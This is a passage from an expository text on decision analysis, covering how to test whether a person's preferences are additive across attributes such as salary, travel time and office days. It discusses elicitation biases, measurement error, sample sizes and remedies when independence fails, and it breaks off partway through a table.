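Subjects stated how many gallons of gasoline were as good as 10 pounds of beef, but in the checks they preferred the gasoline by 51% to 12%, as Slovic's hypothesis predicts. Scale compatibility predicts the opposite. Subjects would have given gasoline extra weight while matching because they were answering in gallons, so they would have named too few gallons and then preferred the beef. If both biases were at work, the prominence of gasoline had the stronger effect.

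### Tests that people pass too easily

One of von Winterfeldt's subjects was indifferent in all 90 checks. His answers alone would fully support every independence condition. In the interview afterwards, he explained that he had recognised how the experimenter constructed the checks and had answered accordingly. He thought that his answers reflected his real preferences because the stakes were so small. When the experimenter multiplied all the amounts by ten, he, like most of the other subjects, disliked risk and preferred balanced gambles.

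Analysts should be suspicious of a client who passes every test quickly, especially if the client knows the theory. Answers are more trustworthy when the alternatives differ more, for example by two hours of travel time instead of ten minutes, because people then have more reason to work out what they want.

Anchoring on the first answer can also produce a false pass. The job seeker who counts weekly hours of travel named €44,000 with five office days and €48,800 with one. Someone with the same preferences who started from €44,000 the second time and adjusted only halfway would say €46,400. The trade-off would then seem to have changed by €2,400 instead of €4,800, and an analyst who allows for careless answers may let it pass.

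Offering a list of salaries instead of a blank doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, present a model in which people value options by going down a list of prices, and their valuations drift towards the middle of the list when an option is hard to compare with the prices. If the analyst used a list from €40,000 to €60,000 in both halves of the test, both answers would drift towards €50,000 and so towards each other. The analyst can also start one series of choices from a high salary and another from a low one. If the two series end at different salaries, the starting point is affecting the answers.

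Leading questions also cause false passes. A person who hears "And that's still the same with one office day, I suppose?" can agree without thinking, and most people would rather not be difficult. Neutral wording with three possible answers helps, but "equally good" can still be a polite way of saying "I don't know". To check, the analyst can raise one of the salaries by €500 and ask again. A respondent who was indifferent should now prefer that job. If they still can't decide, they have no clear preference over a range of salaries, and their first answer didn't identify an exact point of indifference.

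Cailloux and Destercke point to research that treats being unable to compare two options as a distinct kind of answer. Deparis and colleagues let people give this answer explicitly. Danan and Ziegelmeyer proposed that two options are incomparable for a person who would pay a small price to postpone the decision.

A false pass is hardest to detect when people ignore whatever is the same in both options, as Bleichrodt and colleagues feared they would with back pain. Shubatt and Yang build this into their model, in which similar options are easier to compare because people can ignore the features they share, such as the number of office days in both jobs.

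Eye-tracking can't settle whether inattention explains an unchanged trade-off, because someone whose trade-off really doesn't depend on office days has no reason to look at them either. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, recorded how long each of 30 people looked at each attribute while comparing mobile phone contracts. It is better to make the person think about the attribute before answering, for example by asking them to describe a typical week with one office day and then one with five. If the trade-off remains the same, inattention is a less likely reason.

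### Unrealistic combinations

Tests of independence need combinations that rarely exist, and people might answer questions about them carelessly. Vetschera, Weitzl and Wolfsteiner (2014), in *Implausible alternatives in eliciting multi-attribute value functions*, tested this with shops that differed in distance, price, quality and size. One group judged only plausible shops, while the other group's set included combinations as unlikely as a cheap laptop with the fastest processor on the market.

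The researchers looked first at dominance, which people violate if they prefer a shop that is no better on any attribute and worse on at least one. The violation rate was 9.0% in the group with implausible shops and 17.9% in the group with plausible ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The answers of the group with implausible shops were also more consistent with how people should rank the levels of a single attribute, such as a lower price above a higher one.

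The extreme values may have made the difference, and a later paper, *Best-worst Tradeoff method* (2022), interprets the result that way. Among real shops, a low price usually comes with lower quality or a longer trip, so each shop has advantages and disadvantages. When a design breaks these links, some shops are simply better than others, and people can see it. Easier questions may therefore partly explain the result, because the two groups judged different sets of shops and a dominated shop may have been easier to spot in one set than in the other.

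Another possibility is that realistic options let people rely on what they already know. They may assume that a cheap shop has poor quality without reading the line that describes it. A cheap shop with excellent quality forces them to read. Similarly, the job seekers in the earlier example assume that high pay means long evenings.

Shops with implausible combinations of attributes had no effect on how consistent people were about the attributes' relative importance. An analyst testing independence can therefore use such combinations where the test requires them, provided that the person answering can imagine each one.

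### Hard comparisons and slow answers

Some questions produce unreliable answers because the comparison is hard. Shubatt and Yang give the example of a phone plan that costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte. People can easily see that a plan at $11 and $3.45 is better, since it costs five cents more a month and saves a dollar on every gigabyte. A plan at $32 and $1.60 is much harder to judge, because it is cheaper than the first plan only for someone who uses more than about 7.4 gigabytes a month, and many people don't know how much they use.

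One measure of how easy two options are to compare divides the difference in their value by how dissimilar they are across their attributes. In large sets of choices, people were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on a repeated question for the hardest trade-offs than for the easiest. They were also slower and less sure of their answers. When a person is indifferent between two options, the difference in value is zero, so by this measure indifference questions require the hardest comparisons. The test that asks only for choices avoids these comparisons but can miss small changes in a trade-off.

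Shubatt and Yang also explain differently why answers change with the currency. In classic experiments, people choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they rejected. These reversals disappeared on average when people valued the gambles in probabilities instead of money. In Shubatt and Yang's model, reversals occur because some options are harder to compare with prices than others, so their values move further towards the middle of the list, and not because any attribute gains weight. The model also implies that choices between two options are noisy but unbiased. If that is right, using choices in both halves of an independence test is safer than asking for figures in both. The prominence effect is a reason for doubt, because it suggests that choices are biased too.

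Jiang and colleagues assume that people take longer to choose when two options are close in value, and use response times to estimate how strong each preference is. On that assumption, a person who immediately says "equally good" may not have compared the jobs. But hard trade-offs also slow people down, by more than closeness in value explains, so a long pause may mean only that the question was difficult. Someone who sees that office days are irrelevant would also be expected to answer quickly. Analysts can use response times to choose which answers to ask about again, but not to judge whether those answers were right.

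### Do preferences last from one interview to the next?

For *Stakeholder interviews with two MAVT preference elicitation philosophies*, Zheng and Lienert (2018) interviewed the same ten people twice about wastewater infrastructure in Switzerland. The decision involved 19 objectives and six real options. In the first interviews, they gave scores and weights directly. In the second, they compared pairs of hypothetical alternatives, and the researchers worked out the scores and weights from their answers.

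Individual people's preferences sometimes differed considerably between the interviews, but the best options were similar. This is reassuring for someone who only has to pick one of six options, though it is less so for tests of independence, which depend on the trade-offs. The interviews differed in method as well as in time, so they can't show how much people's answers would have changed if they had answered the same questions twice. Both methods also assumed an additive model, and a person with dependent preferences might well seem unstable if the two sets of questions held the other objectives at different levels.

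Cailloux and Destercke quote Tversky's 1969 observation that people who choose repeatedly between the same two options often don't choose the same one every time, without any sign that their tastes have changed. The next section covers the statistical question of how much of this variation in answers a test should tolerate.

Answers may be steadier if people see the levels of the attributes before they state their preferences. Carlson and Bond (2006) found that this weakened the effects of framing and of mentioning an attribute beforehand. It also weakened the decoy effect, in which one of two options becomes more popular when a third, clearly worse than it, is added. Letting people write their own lists of levels worked similarly. An analyst could spend a few minutes showing the job seeker the full range of salaries, journeys and office days before the first question.

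### Preferences built during the interview

These results seem damaging if people arrive with complete preferences that the analyst only has to record, but many psychologists think that people work out much of what they want while answering. On this view, matching and choice give different answers because they lead people to think differently, and neither answer has to be the true one. Zheng and Lienert think that this largely explains why their ten participants changed their answers, and conclude that interviews should help people learn about their own preferences.

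An inconsistency is then useful because it shows the person a question they haven't finished thinking about. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of expected utility theory, for example, reported that he had changed one of his own preferences after thinking it over.

In the interviews that von Winterfeldt held after his experiment, several subjects said that they had named the wrong figure and would correct it. Others had compared the gambles prize by prize, were puzzled by the contradiction, and didn't want to resolve it quickly. When he pressed them, they were more inclined to doubt their comparison of the gambles than their original figure. So an analyst can't assume in advance whether the choice or the figure is wrong. By contrast, subjects had a reason for preferring balanced gambles and kept that preference after he had explained the theory. He distinguishes violations that are biases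 from those that are purposeful, and only the purposeful ones belong in the model.

If questions help to create preferences, as the constructive view holds, then so does asking a client to think again, and the client may simply give the answer the analyst seems to want. Analysts who query only the failed tests will turn some of them into passes and never discover the false passes. It is fairer to return to some failed and some passed tests, read the person's two answers back without saying which one fits the model, and ask which they would stand by.

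## How can a test allow for error in the answers?

Even an unbiased job seeker seldom names exactly the same salary twice. Suppose the answer is €44,000 with five office days and €45,200 with one. The number of office days may matter to this person, or their answer may just vary slightly each time.

### What a few questions can cover

Preferential independence is a claim about every level of every attribute, but an analyst can ask about only some of them. Suppose salaries run from €40,000 to €80,000 in steps of €1,000. A complete check on whether office days affect the trade-off between salary and travel would need a tie at each of the 41 starting salaries for each of the five numbers of office days, or 205 indifference questions for this one pair of attributes. The procedure described earlier, with two starting salaries and two numbers of office days, covers four of these. If people never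 made errors, a single broken tie would disprove independence, but finding no broken ties in only part of the full set would not prove it.

To infer the scores of all levels from a few answers, the analyst has to assume something about the levels in between. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues, 2026) proves that a finite number of matching questions can determine the value functions of two people at once, even if the analyst doesn't know whose answer is whose. The proof assumes that both people add scores, that each score curve consists of straight segments with known end points, and that the answers contain no error. An analyst testing whether scores can be added can't rely on this proof, because it assumes that they can.

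The result also holds only for the ranges the analyst asked about. Nair at Woodward-Clyde, for example, would have had to make new judgements for a policy outside those ranges.

Research on gambles shows how much the range of values tested can matter. Many people prefer a certain €30 to an 80% chance of €40, but prefer a 20% chance of €40 to a 25% chance of €30, although the second pair only divides both probabilities by four. This pattern, the common ratio effect, contradicts expected utility theory. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, count it only when a majority picks the safer option in the first pair and the riskier one in the second. By that standard, 41% of 143 published studies show the effect and 7% show its reverse. In the data from *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects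 Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024), which go beyond the usual prizes and probabilities, the effect and its reverse each appear in 10% of cases. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, found new patterns when they tested other values, which experimenters had hardly explored. An analyst who always asks about salaries near €50,000 could be misled in the same way.

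### How many answers it takes

Suppose each answer is the person's true figure plus a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of €1,000, so that about two thirds of answers fall within €1,000 of the truth. If the errors in two answers are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of √(1,000² + 1,000²), or €1,414. Even when the true trade-off hasn't changed, 5% of differences will exceed about €2,800 (1.96 × €1,414). We therefore can't tell a smaller shift from chance using a single pair of answers, and the €1,200 difference between the two answers above could easily be noise.

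Asking for more pairs and averaging the differences reduces the noise. The analyst first chooses the smallest true shift, D, that the test should detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it (a power of 80%), with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the analyst needs n pairs of answers, where

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 1,414 / D)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For a shift of €1,500, n is 6.97, so the analyst needs seven pairs, or 14 answers. The table gives other cases, rounded up.

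| True shift | Chance that one pair reveals it (error of €1,000) | Pairs needed (error of €1,000) | Pairs needed (error of €2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 11% | 16 | 63 |
| €1,500 | 19% | 7 | 28 |
| €2,400 | 40% | 3 | 11 |
| €4,800 | 92% | 1 | 3 |

For the job seeker who counts weekly hours of travel, the answer shifts by €4,800 between one and five office days, and one pair of answers is usually enough to detect this. Between three and five days it shifts by only €2,400, and one pair will probably not be enough.

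The calculation treats the size of the error as known. If the analyst has to estimate it from the same answers, the test needs nine or ten pairs instead of seven. The calculation also assumes that the errors are equally large in both halves of the test, follow a bell curve and are independent of each other. They aren't independent if someone remembers a figure and repeats it, and seven such answers count as only one. Using different starting salaries makes this less likely, but then the analyst has to assume that the shift is about the same at each of them. More pairs don't reduce the biases in the previous section, because averaging removes only errors that cancel.

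With ten attributes, the analyst has nine pairs of attributes to check, which takes 126 indifference questions at 14 per pair. If each check has a 5% risk of a false alarm, a client whose preferences are fully independent has a 37% chance of failing at least one of the nine. Keeping the overall risk near 5% requires a stricter threshold, which raises the total to 216 questions, and few clients would answer that many.

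An analyst who finds no significant difference should report how large a shift is still consistent with the answers. Suppose seven pairs of answers differ by €400 on average, with a 95% interval from about −€650 to €1,450. A shift of €1,400 then remains possible.

Whether that matters depends on the real options. Job A and job B from the earlier example differ by €3,000 in salary and one hour of daily travel, so the analyst only needs to know whether the hour is worth more or less than €3,000. If the hour is worth €3,600 with three office days, a fall of just over €600 would reverse the recommendation, and detecting a shift that small would take 44 pairs of answers. It is much easier to describe the two jobs with fewer office days and ask which the person would take.

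### Letting formulas compete

The tests so far compare two answers at a time. In *Identifying non-additive multi-attribute value functions based on uncertain indifference statements* (2019), Haag, Lienert, Schuwirth and Reichert pool all the answers, using a method with four steps.

1. Ask for several trade-offs between the same two attributes, at different levels, where analysts usually ask for one.
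2. Write down several candidate formulas, some additive and some not. Each one predicts what the person should answer.
3. Treat each answer as a prediction plus an error, and estimate the constants in each formula from the answers, along with how uncertain they are.
4. Compare the formulas to see which is most adequate and whether the answers call for a non-additive one.

For example, a job seeker says that a second hour of daily travel is worth €2,000 with one office day, €2,900 with three and €6,500 with five. An additive model predicts the same value for any number of office days, and €3,800 fits best. A model based on weekly hours predicts a constant times the number of office days, and the best constant is €1,234. A third model allows any straight line. To compare how well the models fit, the analyst divides each gap between answer and prediction by the standard error of €1,000, squares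 the result and adds the three squares.

| Formula | Predictions for 1, 3 and 5 days | Misfit | Constants to estimate | Misfit plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | €3,800, €3,800, €3,800 | 11.3 | 1 | 13.3 |
| Weekly hours | €1,234, €3,703, €6,171 | 1.3 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Any straight line | €1,550, €3,800, €6,050 | 1.2 | 2 | 5.2 |

If the errors follow a bell curve, the answers are about 150 times as probable under the weekly-hours formula as under the additive one. The straight line fits slightly better still, but it has an extra constant, which nearly always allows a closer fit. Akaike's criterion, a common rule for such comparisons, adds 2 to the misfit for each constant, which puts the weekly-hours formula ahead.

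The larger the error, the less we can learn from the answers. With an error of €3,000, every misfit would be a ninth as large, and the same answers would be less than twice as probable under weekly hours as under the additive formula.

Haag and colleagues combined each of the four river experts' scores level by level up a hierarchy of objectives. They fitted a model for each expert and concluded that non-additive functions are worth considering. Unlike Langhans and Lienert's experts, these four answered trade-off questions, so their answers are better evidence about preferences. But four people are too few to show how common non-additive preferences are, even among river experts.

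The method can only choose among the formulas on the list. If it chooses the additive formula, that formula did better than the others at the levels tested, but an unlisted formula might do better still.

Jiang and colleagues assume an additive value function and let the chance of choosing one phone contract over another rise with the difference in value. They don't compare this model with models that allow dependent preferences, so a person with such preferences would look like someone who makes a lot of mistakes.

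Asking for figures can also save respondents time. In *Reducing Sample Size Requirements by Extending Discrete Choice Experiments to Indifference Elicitation*, Sriwastava and Reichert simulated both kinds of answer and found that indifference questions needed about a tenth as many replies as choice questions for the same accuracy. An indifference reply took about three times as long in a laboratory experiment that Eawag, the Swiss institute for aquatic research, describes alongside the data, so the total time would fall by about two thirds. The saving could be smaller with real people whose figures are biased, because the simulated answers came from the same kind of model that the researchers then fitted.

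### Fitting a surface first

An analyst can also work without a list of formulas. In *Elicitation of Multiattribute Value Functions through High Dimensional Model Representations*, Beccacece, Borgonovo and colleagues (2013) fit a flexible surface to a person's valuations, then measure how far the surface departs from a sum.

The researchers recruited 65 students at Bocconi University in Milan to value one-month mobile phone packages. The packages differed in minutes, text messages and whether they included a "special number" that the student could call without limit. A computer offered a choice between a package and a sum of money, then moved the sum up or down in shrinking steps until the highest amount the student had refused and the lowest they had accepted were at most €5 apart. It recorded the midpoint as the package's value. Each student valued 26 packages, and there was a 10% chance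 that the experimenters would carry out one of the student's choices. The software ended the session for seven students who answered inconsistently, and the researchers excluded six more, leaving 52.

The method splits the fitted surface into an overall average, a curve for minutes, a curve for messages and a remainder. If the student's values are a sum of one score for minutes and one for messages, the remainder is zero. Otherwise, the remainder's share of the total variation measures the interaction between minutes and messages. The table gives the shares for the average and the median of the students' values.

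| Values used | Special number | Minutes | Messages | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | no | 72% | 18% | 9% |
| Average | yes | 65% | 21% | 15% |
| Median | no | 58% | 29% | 13% |
| Median | yes | 50% | 32% | 18% |

Beccacece and colleagues describe the group's preferences as close to additive, with more interaction when the package includes a special number. But individual students' value functions were highly non-additive.

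Errors could explain much of that contrast. The students valued four of the packages twice, and the differences between the two values had an average standard deviation of €8.60. This implies an error of about €6 per answer if the errors are independent, while the packages were worth only €14 to €38 on average. The fitted surface passes through every answer exactly, so each error creates a bump, part of which the method counts as interaction.

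Suppose a student whose values are exactly additive, and otherwise match the group's averages, evaluates the nine packages without a special number that combine 200, 800 and 1,500 minutes with the same numbers of messages. By a rough calculation, an error of €6 in each answer would make about a quarter of the variation in this student's answers look like interaction. Beccacece and colleagues report that the individual interactions were statistically significant. But the share of variation due to interaction can't be negative, so errors push it above zero even for students whose values are additive, and their average share would be expected to be significant too.

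The students' answers show other signs of error. With 800 messages and no special number, 42% of the students valued a package with 1,500 minutes below one with 1,200. For most reversals of this kind, the difference between the two packages' values was small enough to be due to chance.

Averaging over 52 students removes most of the error, but perhaps not enough. Going from 200 to 1,500 messages raised the average value of a package by €5.21 with 200 minutes, €7.61 with 800 minutes and €5.65 with 1,500 minutes. With errors of €6 per answer, the €2.40 difference between the largest and smallest of these increases could easily be due to chance.

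The researchers suggest that the interaction grows because a special number partly replaces ordinary minutes. If so, the special number should be worth less to someone who already has many minutes. In the average values for the packages above, it adds €4.20 with 200 minutes and €4.80 with 1,500, which doesn't fit that explanation.

Even if the answers were exact, a large interaction share would need careful reading. The share refers to values in euros, so it would be above zero for a student who multiplies a score for minutes by a score for messages. Such preferences are still additive, as with the products in earlier sections.

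A test is less sensitive to noise if it starts with an additive function and adds interactions only where they are needed. In *Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria*, Liu, Kadziński and colleagues (2019) learn an additive function and interaction terms for pairs of attributes from options already sorted into classes. The procedure penalises complicated functions to avoid fitting noise. But the penalty can also shrink a real interaction, so a small estimate is weak evidence of additivity. Their computer example confuses dependent preferences with correlated attributes. They expect the number of processor cores and processor speed to interact because computers with many cores usually have fast ones.

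### The error needs a model too

All these methods need assumptions about how people make errors, and work on gambles shows how much those assumptions matter. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) asked whether a long-standing finding, that people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another, shows that preferences are unstable. In their model, each person has one true indifference value. Both the values people state and the choices they make reflect it with random errors that average zero, though the errors may be larger in one task than in the other.

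Suppose a person's true preference never changes: they are indifferent between a two-hour job at €50,000 and a one-hour job at €44,000. The analyst considers a one-hour job at €45,000. With an error of €1,000 when naming figures, the person names a salary below €45,000 as the tie, and so appears to prefer the one-hour job, 84% of the time. With an error of €2,000 when choosing, they pick that job only 69% of the time. The percentages differ even though the preference is the same. If the errors are symmetric, stable preferences imply only that both percentages lie on the same side of 50%. If the errors only average zero, any two percentages are possible.

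O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalysed 323 earlier experiments and, even under their strictest assumptions, could statistically rule out stable preferences in only 20% of them. They also had 424 experiments in which the same people had both chosen and named figures, and there the share was 12%. When they used the links between each person's figures and choices in these data, and assumed that preferences and errors follow bell curves, they rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groups of data. This test found differences that comparing only percentages had missed, although a rejection can also mean that the assumptions about errors are wrong. For tests of independence, this favours keeping each person's answers paired over comparing group averages.

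Echenique and Tserenjigmid are more sceptical of stated figures. They show that when two figures should be equal, comparing their averages or counting how often one exceeds the other can mislead. The count depends on how the errors in the two answers are related, and the averages mislead if the errors arise in the person's sense of value rather than in the figure itself. Suppose a job seeker's true tie is €44,000 in both halves of a test, and errors are equally likely to multiply or divide the answer by some factor. If the factor is 1.1 in the half with one office day and 1.3 in the half with five, the averages are €44,200 and about €45,500, a difference of €1,300 without any change in preferences. With errors nearer €1,000, the difference would be only tens of euros. The problem is more serious for phone packages, where the errors are large compared with the values.

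Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer to have people make the same choice repeatedly, and infer that they prefer the option they choose more than half the time. An analyst could apply this rule to job offers and reject independence only if the majority choice reverses when the office days change. The rule works under many models of error but, like the earlier choice-only test, it can miss a shift if the salaries are badly chosen.

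| Method | Questions | Main assumptions | What it means to find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pairs of ties | 14 answers per pair of attributes to find a shift of €1,500 | Errors are independent, average zero and have a known size | The shift is probably no larger than the interval allows |
| Competing formulas | Several trade-offs per pair of attributes | One of the formulas is nearly right, and so is the model of the errors | The additive formula does as well as the others on the list |
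| Fitted surface | 26 packages for three attributes, each priced by a series of choices | Values change smoothly between packages, and errors are small | Interaction is probably small, since errors tend to inflate it |
| Majority choices | Many repetitions of the same choice, or many people | People prefer what they choose more than half the time | No reversal at the salaries offered |

For one client with a few attributes, comparing competing formulas makes the best use of each answer, especially if the analyst repeats some questions unchanged to see how large the client's errors are.

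## What should be done when a test fails?

Suppose the job seeker's trade-off between salary and travel clearly depends on the number of office days, and errors in the answers are too small to explain it. The analyst may still add scores if ignoring this dependence would never change the choice. If it would, the analyst can redefine the attributes so that preferences become independent, or use a formula that allows for the dependence. Such a formula usually requires the most questions, so it makes sense to try it last.

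### Does the failure change the choice?

Researchers have studied the harm by simulating people's true preferences and comparing a model's ranking with the true one. Stewart (1996) simulated people whose preferences were additive over an ideal set of criteria (attributes). The simulated analyst worked with inconsistent answers and an imperfect set of criteria, with some left out or mixed together. Additive models still identified the true ranking well if the imperfections were moderate and the analyst was careful enough with the score curves.

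*The treatment of uncertainty in multicriteria decision making* (Durbach, 2003) extended these simulations to uncertain outcomes. Each simulated person had 15 options, seven criteria and 50 future scenarios. To violate independence, Durbach blended pairs of criteria. With 10% mixing, one observed criterion was 90% of the first ideal criterion and 10% of the second, and the other was the reverse. The table gives the average true rank of the option that the additive model put first. A perfect model would average 1, and a random pick would average 8.

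| Imperfection | None | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing of criteria (0, 10%, 30%) | 3.07 | 3.14 | 3.55 |
| Criteria left out (0, 1, 2) | 2.41 | 3.22 | 4.12 |
| Straight segments in each score curve (4, 2, 1) | 2.99 | 3.22 | 3.55 |

The left-hand figures are well above 1 because each row averages over the imperfections in the other rows. Mixing 10% of the criteria made almost no difference, and mixing 30% worsened the result by about half a position. Leaving out one criterion worsened it by 0.8 of a position, even though the omitted criteria tended to be the less important ones.

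Without these imperfections, the additive model's first choice had an average true rank of 1.47, even though the simulated people combined their utilities with the multiplicative formula. The average was 5.25 for a model that relied mainly on the most likely scenario. An analyst who is short of time may therefore gain more from describing the uncertainty properly than from refining the formula.

Crude score curves can also do more harm than the table suggests. Durbach reports that a single straight line gave extremely poor results in Stewart's simulations, and attributes the table's milder result to having simulated only one type of curve. Fischer (1972), in *Four Methods for Assessing Multi-Attribute Utilities*, tested four types of curve. For the steepest, a straight line correlated only about 0.7 with the true values, but scoring three levels between the worst and the best raised the correlation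 to 0.97.

Blending criteria violates independence mildly. The job seeker who counts weekly travel hours wants five times as much salary for an hour of travel per office day when there are five office days a week as when there is one. I wouldn't assume that Durbach's figure of half a position applies to such a person.

### Why a high correlation is not enough

The argument that von Winterfeldt cites for the accuracy of additive models comes from the psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan, who claimed in 1974 that even rough weights are good enough. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, repeats an example from an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, who asked people to judge the worth of ellipses. If i, j and k stand for size, eccentricity and greyness, the worth was

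ij + jk + ik

A sum with equal weights had a correlation of 0.97 with this worth. Sums with random positive weights averaged 0.84.

The formula violates preferential independence. When greyness is 1, an ellipse with size 1 and eccentricity 9 is worth 19, less than the 24 for an ellipse with size 4 and eccentricity 4. When greyness is 5, the first is worth 59 and the second 56, so the order reverses. No sum of scores can reproduce this reversal, however well it correlates with the worth.

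Fischer thought people had read too much into the ellipses. He generated 1,000 options at random and gave each a worth equal to the sum of its attributes plus the products of each pair of attributes. Additive approximations correlated 0.96 to 0.99 with this worth. When he replaced the pairwise products with the product of all the attributes, the correlation fell to 0.68 with six attributes and 0.48 with nine. He considered this a problem only for decisions that need more than a ranking, such as choices between gambles. With nine attributes the product is so large that it almost determines the ranking, so adding the logarithms of the attributes gives nearly the same ranking.

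An additive approximation can have a correlation close to 1 with the true worth and still lead to a wrong choice. One example uses thirty job offers that combine salaries of €40,000, €50,000 and €60,000 with one or two hours of daily travel and one to five office days. For the person who counts weekly hours, the best additive approximation subtracts €3,600 for each hour of daily travel and €1,800 for each office day, and its correlation with the true worth is about 0.995. It ranks job B (€47,000, one hour) above job A (€50,000, two hours) whatever the number of office days, but the person prefers A when there are one or two office days.

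The correlation is high because most pairs among the thirty offers are easy to compare. For example, both the model and the person put €60,000 with a short journey far above €40,000 with a long one, which the person could do without an analyst. Once the analyst has removed the dominated offers, each offer in any remaining pair is better than the other on at least one attribute. High salaries then tend to go with long journeys, so salary and shortness of journey are negatively correlated.

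Dawes notes that different weighted sums agree well as long as the attributes aren't negatively correlated. His example is X + 2Y and 2X + Y, which have a correlation of 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If X and Y have a correlation of r instead, the sums have a correlation of (4 + 5r)/(5 + 4r). This is 0.5 when r is −0.5 and zero when r is −0.8. An error in the weights therefore matters most among the options that the person is seriously considering, since their attributes tend to be negatively correlated.

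Dawes defends the correlation coefficient by arguing that most social choices involve picking the better options from a set and that the coefficient reflects ranks well. This defence is reasonable for a graduate school that fills many places, since a few errors in the middle of the list do little harm, but it is less convincing for a job seeker, who takes only one job.

Dawes's account of a decision in Denver shows how much can be settled without a formula. Researchers advising the city in the 1970s had ballistics experts rate police bullets on three things the officials cared about: how well the bullets stopped an attacker, how badly they injured people and how much they endangered bystanders. The officials couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones, and the city adopted a bullet that scored well. Dawes notes that only eight bullets were not dominated by another, so any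 weights would have led to one of those eight.

Comparisons of models on real decisions have had mixed results. Scholten, Maurer and Lienert (2017), in *Comparing multi-criteria decision analysis and integrated assessment*, evaluated 13 ways of supplying water to a Swiss region on 44 objectives, with ten stakeholders and four possible futures. Their five models, which varied in complexity, all identified the same best options, but the rankings weren't identical. The models differed in whether they included stakeholders' preferences and uncertainty, so this wasn't a direct test of adding scores. The best options also performed strongly for every stakeholder and in every future, and such options would win under most formulas. Other comparisons they cite sometimes found the same best option under different models and sometimes didn't.

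Since the general evidence is mixed, the analyst should check the decision at hand, for example by asking about trade-offs at the levels the serious options have. If every offer worth considering has three office days, adding up values based on trade-offs at three days ranks the offers correctly, even if the person would make different trade-offs at one or five.

The analyst can also work out how far the trade-off would have to move to change which job ranks first. Job A pays €3,000 more than job B, and the extra hour can be worth between €1,200 and €6,000, so the failed test could affect the ranking. If job B paid only €43,000, the gap would be €7,000 and job A would be better for any number of office days, so the analyst could keep the additive model for this choice. Finally, the analyst can describe the model's top two options in full and ask which the person would take. If the person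 picks the lower-ranked one, the analyst should look for the reason before going further.

### Changing the attributes

For the job seeker, the simplest repair is to combine daily travel time and office days into one criterion, weekly hours of travel. With one office day, job A becomes €50,000 with two weekly hours and job B becomes €47,000 with one. The job seeker would give up €1,200 of salary to avoid each weekly hour, whatever the salary, so a weighted sum now ranks the two jobs correctly for every number of office days.

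The analyst needs to check that weekly travel hours capture everything that matters about office days and daily travel time. If they do, a person should find four office days with one hour of travel each as good as two office days with two hours each, at the same salary, because both come to four hours a week. Someone who prefers the job with four office days must value them for another reason, perhaps the company of colleagues. The analyst would then keep office days as an attribute alongside weekly hours, and avoid questions about impossible jobs, such as one with ten hours of travel a week, a single office day and at most two hours of travel per day.

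Salary and weekly hours are only two attributes, so the Thomsen condition now needs a test as well. The person might say that

- €50,000 with two weekly hours is as good as €52,400 with four,
- €52,400 with one weekly hour is as good as €53,600 with two.

An additive model then requires that €50,000 with one weekly hour be as good as €53,600 with four. This holds for this person, who values both jobs at €48,800.

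Fischer illustrates merging attributes with pairs of shoes. The value of a wardrobe isn't the sum of separate values for left and right shoes, but the value of the number of pairs may well be something that can be added to the values of other attributes. When no natural quantity exists, the analyst can score the combinations directly, much as the power station team did for salmon. With two journey lengths and five numbers of office days, the person would score ten combinations instead of seven separate levels. The work grows quickly with more levels, since two attributes with ten levels each have 100 combinations.

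Dependence can also come from listing the same concern twice. Suppose a list contains both the length of the journey and how tiring it is. A shorter journey is worth less if tiredness is fixed at its lowest level, because much of its benefit is that it is less tiring. The analyst can ask, "If the journey were shorter but just as tiring, how would that help you?" If the person says it wouldn't, the analyst should drop one of the two attributes. At Woodward-Clyde, such overlaps led the committee to merge two attributes and drop another.

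An analyst shouldn't drop an attribute merely because it failed a test. In Durbach's simulations, leaving out one criterion did more harm than mixing criteria by 30%. Removing one is safe only when the remaining attributes cover the same concern.

Sometimes a test fails because the list of attributes is too short. If the job seeker keeps assuming that highly paid jobs involve long evenings, the analyst can add free time as an attribute, state its level in every job, and repeat the test.

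Narrowing a range helps when the dependence is small within the range that matters. If all the real offers have four or five office days, the hour of travel is worth between €4,800 and €6,000. A model that uses €5,400 is wrong by at most €600, and it can rank two jobs wrongly only if their true worths differ by no more than €600. However, the model no longer covers a new offer with one office day. An analyst who needs to cover both kinds of offer can build one model for jobs with few office days and another for jobs with many, but has to ask more questions to compare offers across the two groups.

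### Formulas for scores that interact

If no sensible change of attributes restores independence, the analyst needs a different formula, and which one depends on the test that failed.

The multiplicative formula, with its interaction constant k, is the best-known alternative to a weighted sum, but it doesn't help when a trade-off depends on a third attribute. If all its factors are positive, its logarithm is a sum, so it gives the same trade-off between salary and travel for every number of office days. It is useful when preferences between gambles aren't additive, or when scores that measure strength of preference don't add up. It has one more constant than a weighted sum, so the analyst has to ask one more indifference question, and for gambles Keeney found this kind of question difficult. If all outcomes are certain, the analyst can often keep the sum and obtain new scores from trade-offs.

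The minimum rule suits people who judge an option by its worst attribute. It needs no weights, but the scores must be comparable across attributes. The analyst has to establish that a salary scoring 25 is as unsatisfactory as a journey scoring 25, and the usual scoring from worst to best on each attribute doesn't ensure this. The rule also ignores every improvement except one in the worst attribute, so it can give two jobs the same rating even when one dominates the other.

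A mixture is less extreme. Suppose a person gives a weight of 40% to the lowest of a job's three scores and 60% to their average. One job scores 1 on salary and 0.2 on the journey, and another scores 0.5 on both.

| Score for office days in both jobs | Lopsided job | Balanced job |
|---|---|---|
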